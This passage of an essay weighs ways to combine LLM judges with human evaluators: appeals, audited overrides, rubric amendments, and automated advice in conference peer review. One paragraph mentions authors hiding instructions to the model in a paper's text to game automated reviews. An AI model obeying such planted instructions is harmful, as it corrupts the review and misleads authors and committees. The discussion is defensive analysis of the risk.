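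Umpires' discretion under the old rules had its own problems. Torey Lovullo, who manages the Arizona Diamondbacks, remembers asking the umpire Dale Ford about a called strike that was well off the plate. Ford agreed that the pitch was outside, but said it would always be called a strike against a weak hitter like Lovullo and not against his star teammate Ken Griffey Jr. Under the new rules, Lovullo could have challenged the call by tapping his helmet.

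This remedy depends on there being a correct answer to check against. The cameras can measure where a ball went better than an umpire can see it, but an LLM judge hearing an appeal about an essay's originality would only add a tenth opinion to those of the nine judges. Appeals to a machine make more sense for the parts of a decision that can be checked, such as the word count, the arithmetic or whether a quotation matches its source.

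### A recommendation that people may override

Employers and courts often let a program recommend a decision and a person make the final one. The hiring and bail studies suggest that people who can override the program freely usually make results worse, although some bail judges improved on the algorithm. Organisations that want to keep the good overrides can limit how many are allowed or review them afterwards.

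Limiting how many scores a judge can change helps if the judge can tell which changes are most likely to be right. Suppose a judge wants to change ten scores. One change has a 90% chance of being an improvement, another has an 80% chance, and the other eight have a 40% chance each. Making all ten should produce, on average, 4.9 improvements and 5.1 mistakes. With a limit of two, a judge who picks the best changes should make 1.7 improvements and 0.3 mistakes.

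Baseball provides some evidence that people can be this selective. Players did much better in the early innings, when a failed challenge could hurt them later in the game. But they also learned quickly whether they were right, which most judges never do. Another problem is that a quota is fixed regardless of how many exceptions come up in a year. If three students reject the question and write excellent essays, a judge with two overrides can make an exception for only two of them. A quota also does little to prevent bribery, because a bribed judge needs only one override.

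Logging and auditing leave the judge free to depart from the program's recommended score. The judge first scores the work without seeing the recommendation, as Texas's markers do, so that it can't influence their first impression. They then see it and choose a final score. The log records the judge's first score, the program's score, the final score, the program's version and a short reason for any change. Later, someone rereads a random sample of the work without knowing who wrote it.

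Even a small audit can deter a persistent cheat. If a judge has changed 20 scores and 8 of the changes were favours, a random sample of five changes will include at least one favour 95% of the time. If only one was a favour, the chance is 25%. Even if the auditor recognises a favour only one time in five, the judge with a single favour has a 5% chance of getting caught, which is above the 3% at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example of a bribed judge.

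The auditor should also reread some unchanged scores. Otherwise a judge can avoid scrutiny by accepting every recommendation, and fear of blame already pushes people to do this, as it did with elected bail judges before a vote. An auditor could learn more by checking who gained from the changes, since the war crimes appeal showed that reading the stated reasons isn't enough.

An organisation could test overrides directly if it can measure a later outcome. For example, an employer could pick one in five of its managers' proposed overrides at random, follow the hiring test in those cases, and compare how long those workers stayed with how long the managers' choices stayed. This would be much harder to justify for bail, where chance would decide who goes to jail.

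### Amending the rubric for everyone

A person who notices a gap in a rubric can fix the rubric instead of correcting individual scores. Texas did this in 2026 for questions that pupils answer by typing a number, word or phrase. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) explains that experts look each year for answers that don't fit the original rules but deserve credit. The state education agency's example is a pupil who types "ferst" when the correct answer is "first". About 27,200 pupils gained credit, and the ratings of nine schools and five districts went up. The essay-scoring program had not scored any of these answers.

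An amendment like this applies to every pupil who wrote "ferst", including those whose districts requested nothing, whereas a successful $50 request helps one pupil and leaves identical answers elsewhere with the old score. Amending the rule therefore treats like cases alike almost automatically, provided that the program can recognise which cases are alike.

For the essay prize, a judge who thinks the dissenting essay deserves better would have to propose new wording for the fourth line. The new line might say that an entry also answers the question if it shows, with evidence the judges can check, that the question rests on a false premise. An LLM judge then rescores all the entries under both wordings. The committee reads every essay whose score changed, with the names removed, and looks for unwanted effects, such as extra points for an entrant who merely asserts that the question is silly.

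This procedure makes the judge state the exception in general terms, which may reveal that it was a bad idea. It also leaves a record that the committee can use next year. But some things are hard to put into a clause, and a longer rubric isn't necessarily clearer. Sharma and colleagues found that automatically expanding rubric items made LLM judges agree with experts much less. For a case unlikely to recur, a logged override may be simpler.

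Amending a criterion is harder to do fairly in a prize competition than it was in Texas, where no pupil lost a point when another got credit for "ferst". If the dissenting essay wins under the new wording, its rival loses a prize it would have won under the published rules. Other entrants may also have noticed the boundary change but kept quiet because they thought they had to accept the question. The society can delay the amendment until next year, which protects those entrants but gives this year's prize to the wrong essay. Or it can announce in advance that the judges may amend a criterion during judging, as long as they apply the change to every entry and publish it with the results.

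### Peer review as a test

Conference peer review is a hard test for all these arrangements, because reviewers disagree widely, authors have a lot at stake and there is no correct answer against which to check a judgement of originality. If a program rejected the papers it predicted with high confidence would fail, and people read the rest, it might reject the unusual paper that most needed a careful reader, because it would have learned from past reviews. Appeals would help an author whose reviewer overlooked a table or misread a proof, since someone can check for those errors, but not an author whose reviewer found the topic dull.

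Conferences have started by using language models to advise reviewers. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, tested this in 2025 in a randomised experiment that Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* A system built from several language models read more than 20,000 reviews and privately sent reviewers suggestions, for example where a comment was vague or rude, but did not score the papers. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average, and assessors who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The 2026 conference of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society, went further and supplemented the human reviews with one by a language model, which did not include a score.

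Longer and more informative reviews are useful to authors, but they don't show that a conference accepted better papers. Repeating the NeurIPS two-committee experiment might not show it either, because committees that read the same automated review would probably agree more often, even when that review was wrong. A better test would plant known errors in some papers, with the authors' consent, and compare how often committees with and without automated reviews found them.

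Authors can also game automated reviews by revising a draft until similar models produce no more criticisms, or by hiding instructions to the model in the text. Neither tactic helps much if the automated review includes no score and a human reviewer checks its claims, but tired reviewers may copy the automated review instead of checking it.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table assumes that organisers log and audit overrides. Without an audit, the third arrangement does much worse against dishonest judges.

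| | Noise | Bias | Dishonest evaluators | Gaming | Unforeseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People take uncertain cases | Low for routine work, but human noise remains in hard cases | The program copies the bias in its training marks, and a random human check may share it | Few openings, since markers can't choose their cases | Entrants can aim for whatever the program confidently rewards | Caught only if the program is unsure or a rule flags them |
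| People decide, with appeals to a machine | Falls only where someone appeals | Victims can correct it on checkable points, if they appeal well | A false call on a checkable point is risky, but a false opinion is safe | Parties with more skill or money get more from appeals | No help, because the machine applies a fixed definition |
| A machine advises and people may override | Low if people rarely override | People can correct the program's bias or add their own | An audit deters repeated favours better than a single one | A person may notice a trick that fooled the program | The best chance for a single odd case |
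| People amend the rubric and a machine applies it | Low if the machine is repeatable | One amendment can remove a bias or spread it to every case | Little to gain from bribing a scorer, but much from capturing the author | People can close a loophole once they find it | Handled for everyone, but only after someone notices |

The history society can combine these methods. Suppose it gets 100 entries and has time to read about 25 properly. An LLM judge could score all 100 with the names removed, and the society could read the top ten and another ten drawn at random from the rest. It could use the remaining places for entries that score 9 or 10 on one line and 3 or less on another, much as Texas sends people the essays on which its two models disagree. The dissenting essay, with its 8, 9, 9 and 2, would get a human reader even if its total didn't reach the top ten. An excellent essay with four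 middling scores would have about a one in nine chance of being read, through the random draw.

Two members would read each selected essay separately before seeing the program's scores. If one of them wanted to reward the dissenting essay, the committee would test the new wording on all 100 entries and record its reasons whether or not it adopted the change. Before announcing the result, it could give the finalists a week to challenge points of fact. If the rival's author then produced a map showing that the census boundary never moved, the dissenting essay's main argument would fail and the rival would win.
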